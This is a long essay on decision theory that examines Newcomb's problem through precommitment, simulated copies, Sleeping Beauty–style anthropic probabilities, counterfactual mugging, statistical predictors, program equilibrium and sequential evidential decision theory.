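Suppose that the night before the predictor scanned her, the chooser resolved to leave the $1,000. The predictor copies the resolution along with the rest of her mind, so the copy remembers making it. Either the resolution is firm enough to survive the sight of a million dollars and will hold for both of them, or it will fail for both. The copy has a reason to keep the resolution even though it didn't exist when the chooser made it. A resolute chooser carries out a plan because she regards it as her own, and the copy has the same grounds for regarding this plan as its own.

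She could also resolve to care about the real chooser's money whether she turns out to be the real chooser or the copy. One view in the LessWrong discussions is that people's preferences change when they see the boxes. Before looking, you care about every version of yourself that might exist afterwards. Once you see an empty box, you stop caring about the versions who see a full one, and your copies start to work against each other. If you expect this change, you have a reason to try to prevent it before the predictor scans you. A settled two-boxer who sees a full box needs very little concern for the real chooser, because she knows she is the copy and has no money of her own to lose.

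Now suppose she resolved nothing before the scan, and the copy firmly resolves to take one box when it sees the million. It keeps its resolution, so the predictor fills the real box and ends the simulation. The copy's thinking never affected the real chooser's brain, so she has to reach the resolution herself. If the simulation was perfect, she will, because she starts from the same state and sees the same thing. But the copy has not bound her, and it didn't need to, because its own choice was enough to fill the box. She would be $1,000 richer if she now took both.

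A resolution made at the boxes helps the copy only through the choice it leads to. If the copy resolves to take one box and then changes its mind, the predictor goes by what the copy finally does. The copy can correctly treat its choice as binding, because that choice determines what goes in the box. The real chooser would be mistaken to think this about her own choice, but she can't tell that she is real.

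Whether a physical device works for the copy depends on how much the predictor models. Neal's predictor has to simulate the chooser's surroundings as well as her thoughts, so it must isolate the rooms where it examines her and where she decides. Suppose a binding bracelet lies on a table beside the boxes. If the simulated room has a bracelet too, the copy can put it on, and the predictor will fill the real box. If the simulated room has no bracelet, the copy has to choose without one. If the real chooser knows the predictor left the bracelet out, she can work out that she is real when she finds one, and wearing it will only cost her $1,000.

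If she put the bracelet on before the scan, the predictor might copy her brain but not the bracelet. The copy would remember putting it on, see its bare wrist, and realise that it was the copy. Nothing would stop it from taking the small box, but if it cared about the real chooser, it would take one box anyway.

A plan that depends on events outside the room runs into the same difficulty. Suppose you try to use a visible prediction to make money on the stock market. If you see that the big box is full, you plan to buy shares, wait for the market to close, and take only the big box if it closed higher that day. This works only if the predictor can foresee the closing price. A predictor that simulates nothing outside two sealed rooms has no closing price to give the copy, so it can't find out what you would do.

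### Is precommitment idle?

Commenters on LessWrong have disagreed about whether committing yourself in advance has any point. One could not see how precommitment was relevant, whether you are real or a simulation, because Omega knows what you will do even if you don't. Another answered that precommitment matters to the person deciding, even if it doesn't matter to Omega, because it lets you agree in advance to cooperate with possible simulations of yourself, when less may be at stake and it is easier to think rationally.

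Someone else asked why precommitment was necessary, since if you are confident that the predictor will foresee your choice and fill the box accordingly, you can work out that one-boxing has the higher expected value and then do it. The defender of precommitment accepted this for a strictly rational agent. But people often rely on decisions they have worked out beforehand, and may choose differently under stress.

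The argument from Omega's knowledge isn't convincing. One commenter compared it to telling someone who plans to fight a physically weak Omega that there is no point in getting stronger, because Omega already knows what will happen. What Omega knows depends on what you are like, which you can change by training or by making a resolution. The sceptics' better argument was that a perfect simulation of you won't do anything you wouldn't do, so you can just take one box when the time comes. If you are certain to do that, a precommitment adds nothing.

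Fewer people can be certain of taking only the big box when the boxes are transparent. An evidential decision theorist needs no commitment to do so when the big box is opaque, but if he can see the million and is sure that he is real, he will take both boxes. His simulated copy will be just as sure that it is real, so it will also take both, and the predictor will leave the real big box empty. To get the million, he therefore has to commit himself to taking only the big box before he looks.

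The phrase "agreeing to cooperate" also fits only a resolution made before the scan, when there is one person and she can decide what both the copy and the real chooser will do. After the scan, the two can't communicate, and neither can hold the other to an agreement.

The commenters also disagreed about what precommitment is. One described it as following a simple instruction, which you either do or don't do, and which takes no willpower. On this view, someone who only wishes very hard to take one box, and then does whatever seems best at the time, has in effect precommitted to taking both. A critic replied that people can't follow instructions perfectly forever, but the problem only requires them to take one box once.

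### Putting money in escrow

A chooser who doesn't trust her resolve can make it expensive to break. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem* considers a chooser who puts $1,001 in escrow before seeing the boxes and gets it back only if she takes only the big box. Taking the small box too would gain her $1,000 but lose her the $1,001. She will therefore leave the small box whether the big box is full or empty, and a perfect predictor will have foreseen this and filled the big box.

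The post's author is unsure whether EDT recommends making the deposit. An evidential decision theorist who assumes that he will take one box expects $1,000,000 with or without a deposit, so he would not pay even a small fee to make one. He sees a benefit only if he predicts that without the deposit he will look at the boxes, take both and get $1,000, while with it he will take one and get $1,000,000.

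This reasoning resembles what decision theorists call sophisticated choice, in which you plan by working backwards from what you expect to do at the last stage. The author worries that it may not count as sophisticated choice, because the likely payoffs at the last stage depend on what you do earlier. That doesn't seem to be a problem, since planners often change their later incentives on purpose. A resolute chooser could carry out her plan without a deposit.

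The deadline for the deposit depends on your decision theory. An evidential decision theorist can make the deposit at any time before he looks, even after the predictor has filled the box, because having made it is still good news about what he will see. A causal decision theorist who is sure that she is real has to make it before the predictor examines her, as with the bracelet.

If she makes the deposit in time, she no longer needs to know how likely she is to be the copy. If she is the copy, taking one box leads the predictor to put the million in the real box. If she is real, taking one box leaves her $1 better off than taking both. The escrow account needn't be in the simulated room, because the copy will remember making the deposit. The copy can't lose the deposit by taking both boxes, but it doesn't know it is the copy.

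### Being switched off and breaking the simulation

One LessWrong reader thought it was safer to take both boxes, because taking one would reveal that he knew he was in a simulation, and Omega might turn him off. Another reader saw no likely connection between that choice and being turned off. Omega also couldn't infer much about what he knew, since many people take one box for reasons unrelated to simulations.

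There might also be no real chooser for the copy to help. Neal sets this possibility aside, though he says it would be a serious concern in reality. If there is no real chooser and no money, nobody gets richer either way, so the possibility doesn't favour either choice.

It would matter more if the predictor were simulating you for a different game, such as Newcomb's Revenge, where it fills the boxes to reward people who would take both boxes here. A copy that took one box would then lose the real chooser a million dollars. If you have an even chance of being a copy, you should still take one box, unless you think the predictor is about as likely to use a copy's choice for the reverse game as for the one it described.

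Another commenter claimed that you "break the simulation" if you don't do what the predictor predicted. But if you are the copy, the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet and will base it on whatever you do. If you are real, the simulation is already over, and acting differently would only show that it was inaccurate.

You could try to spite the predictor by following the rebel's policy, which is to take both boxes if the big one is full and only the big one if it is empty. If the predictor shows its simulated copy of you a full box, the copy will take both, so the predictor will leave the real big box empty. You will then take only that box and get nothing. The predictor won't have made a mistake, because it predicted only what you would do if you saw a full box.

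## Imperfect predictors and several copies: how likely you are to be the simulation

A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes may not run a copy of you every time, and a cautious one may run several. An even chance of being a copy is then no longer the obvious assumption, so a causal decision theorist needs another way to estimate that chance before she can calculate the expected value of taking one box.

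### A predictor that is right three times in four

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a predictor that is 75% accurate. It fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if you take one box and 0.25 if you take both. Judged in advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

The predictor could reach this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it simulates nobody and randomly fills the box or leaves it empty. If the coin lands tails, it runs one copy of you and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. A one-boxer will find the million half the time after heads and every time after tails, or 75% of the time overall. When you face the boxes, you know this procedure but not how the coin landed. There is only one chooser after heads, who is real, but after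 tails there are two, and neither can tell whether she is real or simulated.

This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about belief Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

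Halfers answer one half. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

In the Newcomb case, a halfer gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and then divides the half for tails equally between the copy and the real chooser. Her probability of being the copy is 1/4. A thirder thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails or the copy after tails, so her probability of being the copy is 1/3. As before, taking one box gains the real chooser $1,000,000 if you are the copy and costs her $1,000 if you are real. Rounded to the nearest dollar, CDT gives:

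| | Chance that you are the copy | Expected gain from being the copy | Expected loss from being real | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $250,000 | $750 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $333,333 | $667 | $332,667 |

### When the difference matters

With a million dollars at stake, halfers and thirders both take one box. They can disagree if the prize is smaller. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability m and otherwise guesses, so that its accuracy is (1 + m)/2, and let M be the prize. Judged in advance, the advantage of one-boxing is:

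m × M − $1,000

At the boxes, a thirder who follows CDT gets:

(m × M − $1,000) / (1 + m)

The divisor, 1 + m, is the average number of choosers per game. Dividing by a positive number can't change which option is better, so the thirder always agrees with the verdict that she would have reached in advance. A halfer gets:

(m/2) × M − (1 − m/2) × $1,000

For a prize of $10,000 and an accuracy of 57%, m is 0.14. Evaluated in advance, one-boxing is then worth $400 more than two-boxing. At the boxes, the thirder calculates that one-boxing is worth about $351 more, but the halfer calculates that it is worth $230 less and takes both boxes.

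Copies that influence nothing are a bigger problem for halfers. Suppose the 75% predictor has a colleague who, whenever the coin lands tails, runs another thousand copies of you and never tells anyone what they chose. After tails there are now 1,002 choosers, so a halfer's chance of being the copy that matters falls to about 1 in 2,000. Even with a million-dollar prize, a halfer should then take both boxes, which is better by about $1.50 in expectation. A thirder should still take one box, which is better by about $995. It is hard to believe that running these extra copies could give you a reason to change your choice.

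But thirders also face an awkward result, since in the same story they will be 99.9% sure that the coin landed tails just because tails would have produced more choosers. Someone who finds this absurd may prefer to stay a halfer and give up CDT.

### Many models for one predictor

The coin is only one way to explain an accuracy of 75%. Perhaps the predictor always runs a copy, but follows the copy's choice three times out of four and does the opposite the rest of the time. Your chance of being the copy is then 1/2. However, if you are the copy, taking one box raises the chance of a full box by only 50 percentage points, so one-boxing is better by:

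½ × $500,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500

The recommendation is the same as in the coin model, although the chance of being the copy has risen from a third to a half. That chance would rise further if the predictor also ran some copies and ignored them. Cooper and colleagues show that every simulation model that fits the predictor's behaviour gives a thirder who follows CDT the same set of acceptable policies. You can therefore work out what to do if you know how accurate the predictor is, even if you don't know how it works or how likely you are to be the copy.

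Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that this method works whenever things depend on your choice only through exact copies of you. In such cases, if a thirder who follows CDT expects to follow the ex ante optimal policy, she never has a reason to do anything else. To see how far the method extends, Cooper and colleagues ask whether we can redescribe every problem like Newcomb's as one with copies. They judge policies in advance as EDT would, so they count one-boxing as optimal even if the predictor read your DNA at birth.

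A dependence function, F, can describe each problem. If you act in a certain way with probability p, then F(p) is the probability that another agent, such as a predictor or a twin, acts in the corresponding way. For the 75% predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that you take one box and F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. One copy is enough to produce a straight line like this.

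### Dorothea and Theodora

Their harder example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin, Theodora, have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent or defect by testifying against her. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask for her decision. Dorothea gets 3 units of value if Theodora stays silent both times, and 2 more if she herself testifies.

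Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does, but she is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect to 5/6 if she is certain to cooperate. Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time she woke, she ran three copies of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora did this. Two awakenings with three copies each give six copies plus Dorothea herself, so a thirder in her position assigns probability 1/7 to being Dorothea and 6/7 to being a copy.

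If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2 units. If she is a copy, her choice matters only when the other two copies at that awakening disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Her vote then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other awakening, in which case it is worth 3 units. The advantage of cooperating is therefore:

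6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

Before the arrest, Dorothea's best policy would be to cooperate with a probability p of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 units. At that value of p, the two terms cancel, so she has no reason to change her policy and CDT permits it. But the terms also cancel when p is about 0.36, so CDT permits that policy too, even though it is worth only about 1.68 units and is the worst she could follow.

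It also permits her to defect every time, which is worth about 2.08. If she is certain to defect, so are all the copies, and a single copy that cooperated would be outvoted. The chooser with two copies in the transparent-box problem faced the same difficulty, since neither copy could get the box filled alone.

### When no number of copies will do

In another version, Dorothea takes medication that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Theodora cooperates at each awakening with a probability equal to the square root of this, so the probability that she cooperates both times is also 0.1 + 0.8p. Dorothea's best policy in advance is to cooperate with certainty whenever the medication doesn't make her choose at random.

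No finite number of copies can reproduce a square root, because if Theodora bases her decision on what a fixed number of copies do, her probability of cooperating must be a polynomial in p. Copies can't produce every polynomial either. For example, they can't produce 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0. When p is one half, the copies will sometimes all defect, and Theodora couldn't then tell them from copies that were certain to defect.

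Theodora can get round this by running more and more copies. Cooper and colleagues prove that enough copies can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as you like, and that the best policies for the approximations approach those for the original problem.

The other way uses no copies at all. Ordinary thirding makes your probability of being in a situation proportional to how many times you expect someone to be in it. Generalised Generalised Thirding, or GGT, also multiplies this number by a weight, ρ, which depends on how strongly the other party's behaviour responds to a small change in yours. The weight has to satisfy:

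F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ(π′) − F(π))

Here π is the policy you expect to follow, π′ is another policy, and ε is a very small number. The left-hand side is therefore what the other party does if you move slightly from π towards π′. The function τ translates your acts into theirs. The equation requires their behaviour to move towards τ(π′) at ρ times the rate at which yours moves towards π′.

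In the medicated version, suitable weights are 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice. Dorothea's probability of being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6, and her probability of being Theodora is 5/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2 units. If she is Theodora, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 units. Overall, cooperating is better by:

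5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

CDT therefore recommends the policy that is best in advance, even though the case involves no simulation. As with copies, other weights would also satisfy the equation and give Dorothea a different probability of being herself.

### What the proofs leave open

Cooper and colleagues prove that GGT works for any dependence function smooth enough to have a slope everywhere. CDT then permits exactly those policies at which expected value, judged in advance, has a zero or downward slope in every direction. These always include the best policy, but also policies that are better only than their near neighbours. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, which is why CDT permits Dorothea's worst policy. A causal decision theorist can use these probabilities to defend the best policy once she expects to follow it, but they don't give her a reason to settle on it.

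The method fails if the other party's behaviour jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about who you are will lead CDT to permit the best policy. Reasonable beliefs, for them, must give you some chance of being any exact copy of you that might exist, treat your act as making that copy act in the same way, and give you no chance of being in a situation that can't arise. (They also assume that copies who choose at random do so independently of one another.)

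A simple case shows how a jump causes trouble. Suppose the predictor measures how likely you are to take only the opaque box, and fills that box if the probability is at least 90%. Your best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly 90%, which guarantees the million and gives you a 10% chance of the extra $1,000. CDT permits you to leave the choice to chance only if the two acts look equally good, so your expected gain from influencing the predictor would have to equal your expected loss from leaving the $1,000 if you are real. If your beliefs balance these for a prize of $1 million, they won't balance them for a prize of $2 million, although the best policy is the same. Unless how likely you think you are to be the simulation can depend on the size of the prize, CDT will rule out the best policy in at least one of these games.

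### A losing bet with two copies

When a predictor runs several copies, it is easy to count the same payment more than once. Counterfactual mugging with a slightly unfavourable bet is a clear example.

Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $101. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Someone with a policy of paying will lose $101 half the time and gain $100 half the time, an average loss of $0.50 a game, so it would be better to refuse.

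Now suppose that Omega makes its prediction by running two copies of you, only after tails, and tells each of them that the coin landed heads. If Omega asks you for money, a thirder will say that you have a 1/3 chance of being the real person and a 2/3 chance of being a copy. She might then reason that paying costs $101 if she is real and gains $100 if she is a copy, so that paying is better by:

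2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

She will pay, and over many games she will lose money. Critics of the simulation argument could say that it makes people easy victims for anyone who can run a second copy.

The mistake is to credit each copy with the whole $100, since Omega makes only one payment. The value of a copy's answer depends on how Omega uses it. Suppose Omega picks one of the two copies at random and goes by its answer. A copy that pays then has a 50% chance of making a difference, so paying is worth $50 to it. The expected gain is 2/3 × $50 = $33.33 and the expected loss is 1/3 × $101 = $33.67, so a thirder who follows CDT refuses. The difference before rounding is a third of a dollar, which is the average loss of $0.50 divided by 1.5, the average number of choosers per game.

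Suppose instead that Omega gives you the $100 only if both copies pay. If you expect to pay, you should expect any other copy to pay too. Your payment would then complete the pair, and paying is better by $33. If you expect to refuse, you should expect any other copy to refuse too, so paying would achieve nothing and cost you $33.67 on average. Paying and refusing are both stable, and CDT permits either, although only refusing is the best policy in advance. This is Dorothea's difficulty again, and avoiding double counting doesn't remove it.

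A halfer who credits each copy with the whole $100 gets the right answer:

1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $101 = −$0.50

The halfer's probability for tails stays at one half no matter how many copies Omega runs, so she can treat the copies' answers as a single decision, as an evidential decision theorist would. The careless thirder also treats them as a single decision, but she has already counted the second copy in her probabilities, so she counts it twice.

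Halfers who follow CDT have the opposite problem. If Omega picks a copy at random and the payment after tails is $150, a policy of paying gains $24.50 a game on average. A halfer who counts only the effects of her own answer still refuses, because she values paying at 1/2 × $75 − 1/2 × $101 = −$13.

### Prediction by statistics

Neal, by contrast, points out that a predictor that is right three times out of four doesn't have to simulate anyone. He thinks a rich person with few scruples could set one up today.

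Like the predictor in his town of Norwegians and Italians, this one sorts people into categories. It might record whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 categories. Some probably influence people's choices, while others, such as height, might help predict them only because they are associated with something else, such as sex.

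The predictor also has to know how many people in each category take one box. It can't ask them, since people often don't do what they say they will. Neal suggests that it lie to a sample of people instead. It tells them that their predictor is, say, 70% accurate, bribes others to vouch for its record, and watches what the sample chooses. If the results would allow it to predict with 70% accuracy, it can start playing real games and truthfully tell new players that it is 70% accurate. If not, it tries a lower figure on a new sample.

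A predictor that always predicted the more common choice in each category would be better at recognising two-boxers than one-boxers, or the reverse. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. The predictor would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicted one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one, it would be right for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

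One experiment gives this a little support. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice by analysing their answers to earlier questions. There was no such program, but 65% of them took one box. Afterwards, they found a simple rule, based on those earlier answers, that would have been right for 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures probably overstate how well the rule would do with new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it to fit the same 40. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

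The game is a Newcomb problem only if your choice is still evidence about what is in the box. Your choice isn't evidence if you know your category and how the predictor treats it. If you don't know your category, or know nothing that distinguishes it from the others, you should think the predictor is as likely to be right about you as about anyone else.

Partial knowledge can change this without removing the problem. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate and sorts people into two categories, one containing 80% of them. On Neal's assumptions, someone who knows only that she is in the smaller category should think the predictor has about a 63% chance of being right about her. EDT recommends one box whenever that chance is above 50.05%. Neal sees a greater threat in what people know about their own thoughts. If you come up with an argument for two-boxing that seems new and clever to you, you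 may doubt that a predictor relying on your height and education could have anticipated it.

This predictor never creates a copy. Your chance of being one is zero, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

### The lesion and the impersonal predictor

Neal knows that repeating the causal argument won't persuade one-boxers, so he starts with a case in which nearly everyone already accepts it. In this case, Susan believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain, even though smoking would be bad news about her health.

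Defenders of EDT often reply that Susan already knows from her craving that she probably has the lesion, so lighting a cigarette gives her no further bad news. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone craves cigarettes and knows the medical facts, and the lesion influences which decision theory people follow. Susan now has no evidence of the lesion before she decides, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining can't remove the lesion.

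His next case is closer to Newcomb's problem. In what he calls the impersonal problem, the predictor makes the same prediction for every player. It has found out what proportion of the population takes one box, and it fills everyone's opaque box if the proportion is more than half and leaves everyone's empty if it is less. Suppose you know that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, but have no idea which. If you think you are a typical member of the population, your own choice is evidence. You are four times as likely to take one box if the proportion is 80%, so on finding that you have taken one box, you should be 80% confident that the box is full:

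(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, the same as with a predictor that is 80% accurate. But this predictor filled your box or left it empty based on what other people do, without examining you. In either population, two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers. A one-boxer who asks a two-boxer "Why ain'cha rich?" has to compare people from two populations, only one of which exists.

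An evidential decision theorist can answer that you don't know which population is the real one, and that your choice is the best evidence you have. Your choice is evidence, but the impersonal problem makes it harder to believe that this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

### Who might you be?

If someone identifies with anything that predicts her accurately, it shouldn't matter to her that these predictors simulate nobody. She could treat the predictor that is right 77% of the time as if it ran a copy of her in 54% of games and guessed in the rest. As a thirder, she would then have about a 35% chance of being the copy, and one-boxing would be $350,000 better than two-boxing, whereas for Neal it is $1,000 worse.

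He treats the chance that you are a copy as a question of fact. If the predictor has only a filing cabinet, there is no copy that you could be. Cooper and colleagues instead look for beliefs that would justify the best policy, and they deliberately leave open how the other party comes to depend on you. They don't require that you and the other party see the same things. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can look down and see which twin she is. But if each is therefore certain that she isn't the other, CDT recommends defecting. Cooper and colleagues would rather let each twin keep some probability of being the other.

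Someone who goes this far has to explain where to stop, because a dependence function doesn't distinguish a prediction from a lesion. Susan's smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, just as one-boxing is evidence of a full box. If she identified with whatever her choice is evidence about, she would think she might be her own lesion, and she would give up smoking to prevent the lesion. Someone who reasoned the same way in the impersonal problem would think she might be the result of a survey.

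One answer is that you should identify only with something that behaves exactly as you do, which rules out a prediction with 77% accuracy. Another is that you should identify only with something that reaches your choice through reasoning like yours. A predictor that relies on height and place of birth doesn't reason that way. With either restriction, a causal decision theorist would agree with Neal about predictors that use statistics.

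One-boxers will dislike one consequence of his own view. Suppose two predictors are both right 77% of the time, but one sometimes runs conscious copies while the other uses statistics. Any given policy earns you the same amount on average against either predictor. Yet on his reasoning you should take one box from the predictor that might be running you now, and both boxes from the one that uses statistics. One-boxers will ask why the predictor's method should matter if the money is the same. A causal decision theorist will answer that only the predictor that runs copies gives you any chance of affecting what goes into the box.

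## A deterministic program and a chooser with dice: is the act settled in advance?

A predictor's accuracy depends on the chooser as well as on the prediction method. Some computer programs always give the same output for the same input, so a predictor that has the code can run it to see what the program will do. But if a person lets a radioactive atom decide for her, nobody can work out her choice in advance, because nobody can work out when an atom will decay. Both cases have led people to doubt that Newcomb's problem makes sense, since the program seems to have nothing left to decide and the person's choice seems impossible to foresee.

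### A program that can do only one thing

In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson divides people into one-boxers, two-boxers and "Wittgensteins", who think the problem contradicts itself. The Wittgensteins argue that you would have no free will if the predictor existed, so it can't exist, because you are making a choice. A reader called Gilad similarly argued that if one machine always predicts another's output, the second machine has no free choice.

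The usual reply is to compare what different programs earn. A program whose code leads it to take one box collects $1,000,000, and one whose code leads it to take both collects $1,000. A programmer about to enter one of them in the game would care very much which it was, whether or not she called its output a choice.

People ordinarily say that a chess program chooses its moves, although anyone with the code and enough time could work them out beforehand. The program compares the available moves and returns the best one it can find, and in a different position it would return a different move. Someone who doubts that programs choose may point to a program written to print zeros. That program doesn't seem to choose zeros, because it would print them whatever you told it. A program that reads a description of Newcomb's problem and compares the two options chooses in the same sense as the chess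 program.

This answers the objection that there is no choice to make, but it doesn't show which choice is right. A two-boxer can agree that the one-boxing program earns more and still say that Omega rewarded the program's code rather than its act.

A program can also lack information about its own output until it has finished computing it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, by Everitt, Leike and Hutter, relies on this. Its agents follow deterministic rules, but each agent's beliefs give every available act a probability above zero. Otherwise, an agent couldn't work out what an act would be evidence for, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. The agent's beliefs about its own acts are therefore slightly wrong, but it needs them to compare its options.

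### What would have happened otherwise

Toby Ord asks what it means to say that a deterministic chooser could have chosen differently. A common answer is that you could have taken one box if you would have done so had you wanted to. In a deterministic world your wants have causes, so you would have wanted something else only if history had gone differently at some point. Ord argues that the right choice depends on where you place that change.

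If you had chosen differently, history might have diverged from its actual course just before your choice, when a small miracle changed what you wanted. Omega couldn't have predicted the miracle, so the contents of the box would be the same. Or history might have diverged before Omega made its prediction, perhaps because the world began in a slightly different state. Omega would then have foreseen your different choice and filled the box accordingly.

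With a perfect predictor, the two readings give these payoffs:

| | Actual payoff | If it had chosen otherwise: late departure | If it had chosen otherwise: early departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing program | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing program | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Both programs do better by taking both boxes on the late reading and by taking one box on the early reading. Ord considers the readings equally valid and thinks one-boxers and two-boxers simply find different ones natural.

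Each reading has an awkward feature. In a late departure, the program malfunctions by doing something its code doesn't specify, and it seems odd to judge a decision by what would have happened in that case. An early departure doesn't require a choice to change the past, although it seems to. In the imagined history, the different code comes first, Omega reads it, and the program acts afterwards, so causes run forwards just as they do in the actual history.

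A more serious difficulty for the early reading is deciding how early history should depart from its actual course. Susan, who believes that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, might ask what would have happened if she had abstained. If history departs early enough to remove the lesion, she would probably have avoided cancer, so she seems to have a reason not to smoke. A one-boxer could avoid this result by placing the departure in the chooser's decision procedure and leaving its causes unchanged. Omega's prediction would then change, since Omega read the procedure, but Susan would still have the lesion.

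That restriction gives many one-boxers the pair of verdicts they want, though it won't satisfy a causal decision theorist. She already agrees that different code would have caused a different prediction, but she doubts that a program deciding how many boxes to take should evaluate the act by imagining that it had different code.

### When submitting code is the commitment

The dispute disappears if someone chooses the code before the predictor reads it. Boaz, another of Aaronson's readers, suggested that your free will consists in choosing which circuit to run, and that you must then give the circuit to the predictor. You would obviously choose one that takes one box. Aaronson liked this description. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that you are better off taking both boxes once you are choosing, but better off being a one-boxer just before the predictor gets its last data on you. Aaronson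 replied that the problem is strange because those two moments are supposed to be identical. They are identical only if the predictor's last data come from simulating the choice itself. They are separate when, for example, someone submits a program.

Game theorists have studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing their own while the other's stayed the same. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

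Neal gives a version with the same sums as Newcomb's problem. Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer, and each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payments, each gets the chance to cancel the other's million and pay herself $1,000 instead. They can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money.

| | Sue leaves the payment | Sue changes it |
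|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the payment | $1,000,000 each | Alice $0, Sue $1,001,000 |
| Alice changes it | Alice $1,001,000, Sue $0 | $1,000 each |

Under CDT, both women should change the payment, since each gets $1,000 more by doing so whatever the other does. They end up with $1,000 each. Under EDT, Alice should leave the payment alone if doing so raises her probability that Sue will do the same by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Neal thinks changing it is rational. He points out that Sue's choice doesn't predict Alice's in particular, because it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type.

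Now suppose each woman has to submit a program to decide for her, and she can't intervene afterwards. Alice submits a program that leaves the payment alone if Sue's code is identical to its own and changes it otherwise. If Sue submits the same program, both get $1,000,000. If Alice submits anything else, Sue's program will cancel Alice's million, and Alice will get at most $1,000. So neither woman gains by switching programs.

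This reasoning is entirely causal, because Sue's program reads Alice's submission and is influenced by it. Alice doesn't have to wonder whether she is a copy or treat a later choice as though it had been binding earlier. But she does have to expect the right submission from Sue, because two programs that always change the payment are also in equilibrium, and with those Alice and Sue earn only $1,000 each.

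Comparing code letter by letter is also fragile, since one extra space in Sue's program would cost both women their million. Another kind of program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs can prove they will cooperate with each other.

A third kind uses simulation. With a small probability, say 1%, it leaves the payment alone without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies that program's choice. If both women submit this program, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 100 calls on average. The last program in the chain always leaves the payment alone, and all the others copy that choice. If Alice instead submits a program that always changes the payment, Sue's program will leave hers alone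 only 1% of the time, and Alice will get $11,000 on average.

The commitment holds only if nobody can override the program. If Alice could log in after Sue's program had read her code, she could gain $1,000 by changing the payment, and according to CDT she should. A program that is already running when it meets Omega differs from Alice because it did not submit any code itself, though its programmer may have chosen its code with Omega in mind, as Alice did with Sue.

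### Evidence from an act and from a policy

An evidential decision theorist might try to get the benefit of submitting a program without submitting one, by treating his whole policy as evidence. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter describe two ways of applying EDT to an agent that makes a series of choices. One version conditions only on the agent's next act, and the other on everything the agent would do from now on.

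They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent may meet a kitten, and before that he can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Stroking the kitten would be pleasant and wouldn't cause an infection, but it would be evidence that he already had one. Under both versions of EDT, he therefore shouldn't stroke it.

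An agent who conditions on his policy notes at the start that he wouldn't stroke a kitten if he met one. He takes this as evidence that he is healthy, so he doesn't pay the doctor. An agent who conditions only on his next act doesn't have this evidence yet, so he pays. An agent who follows CDT also pays, and later strokes the kitten.

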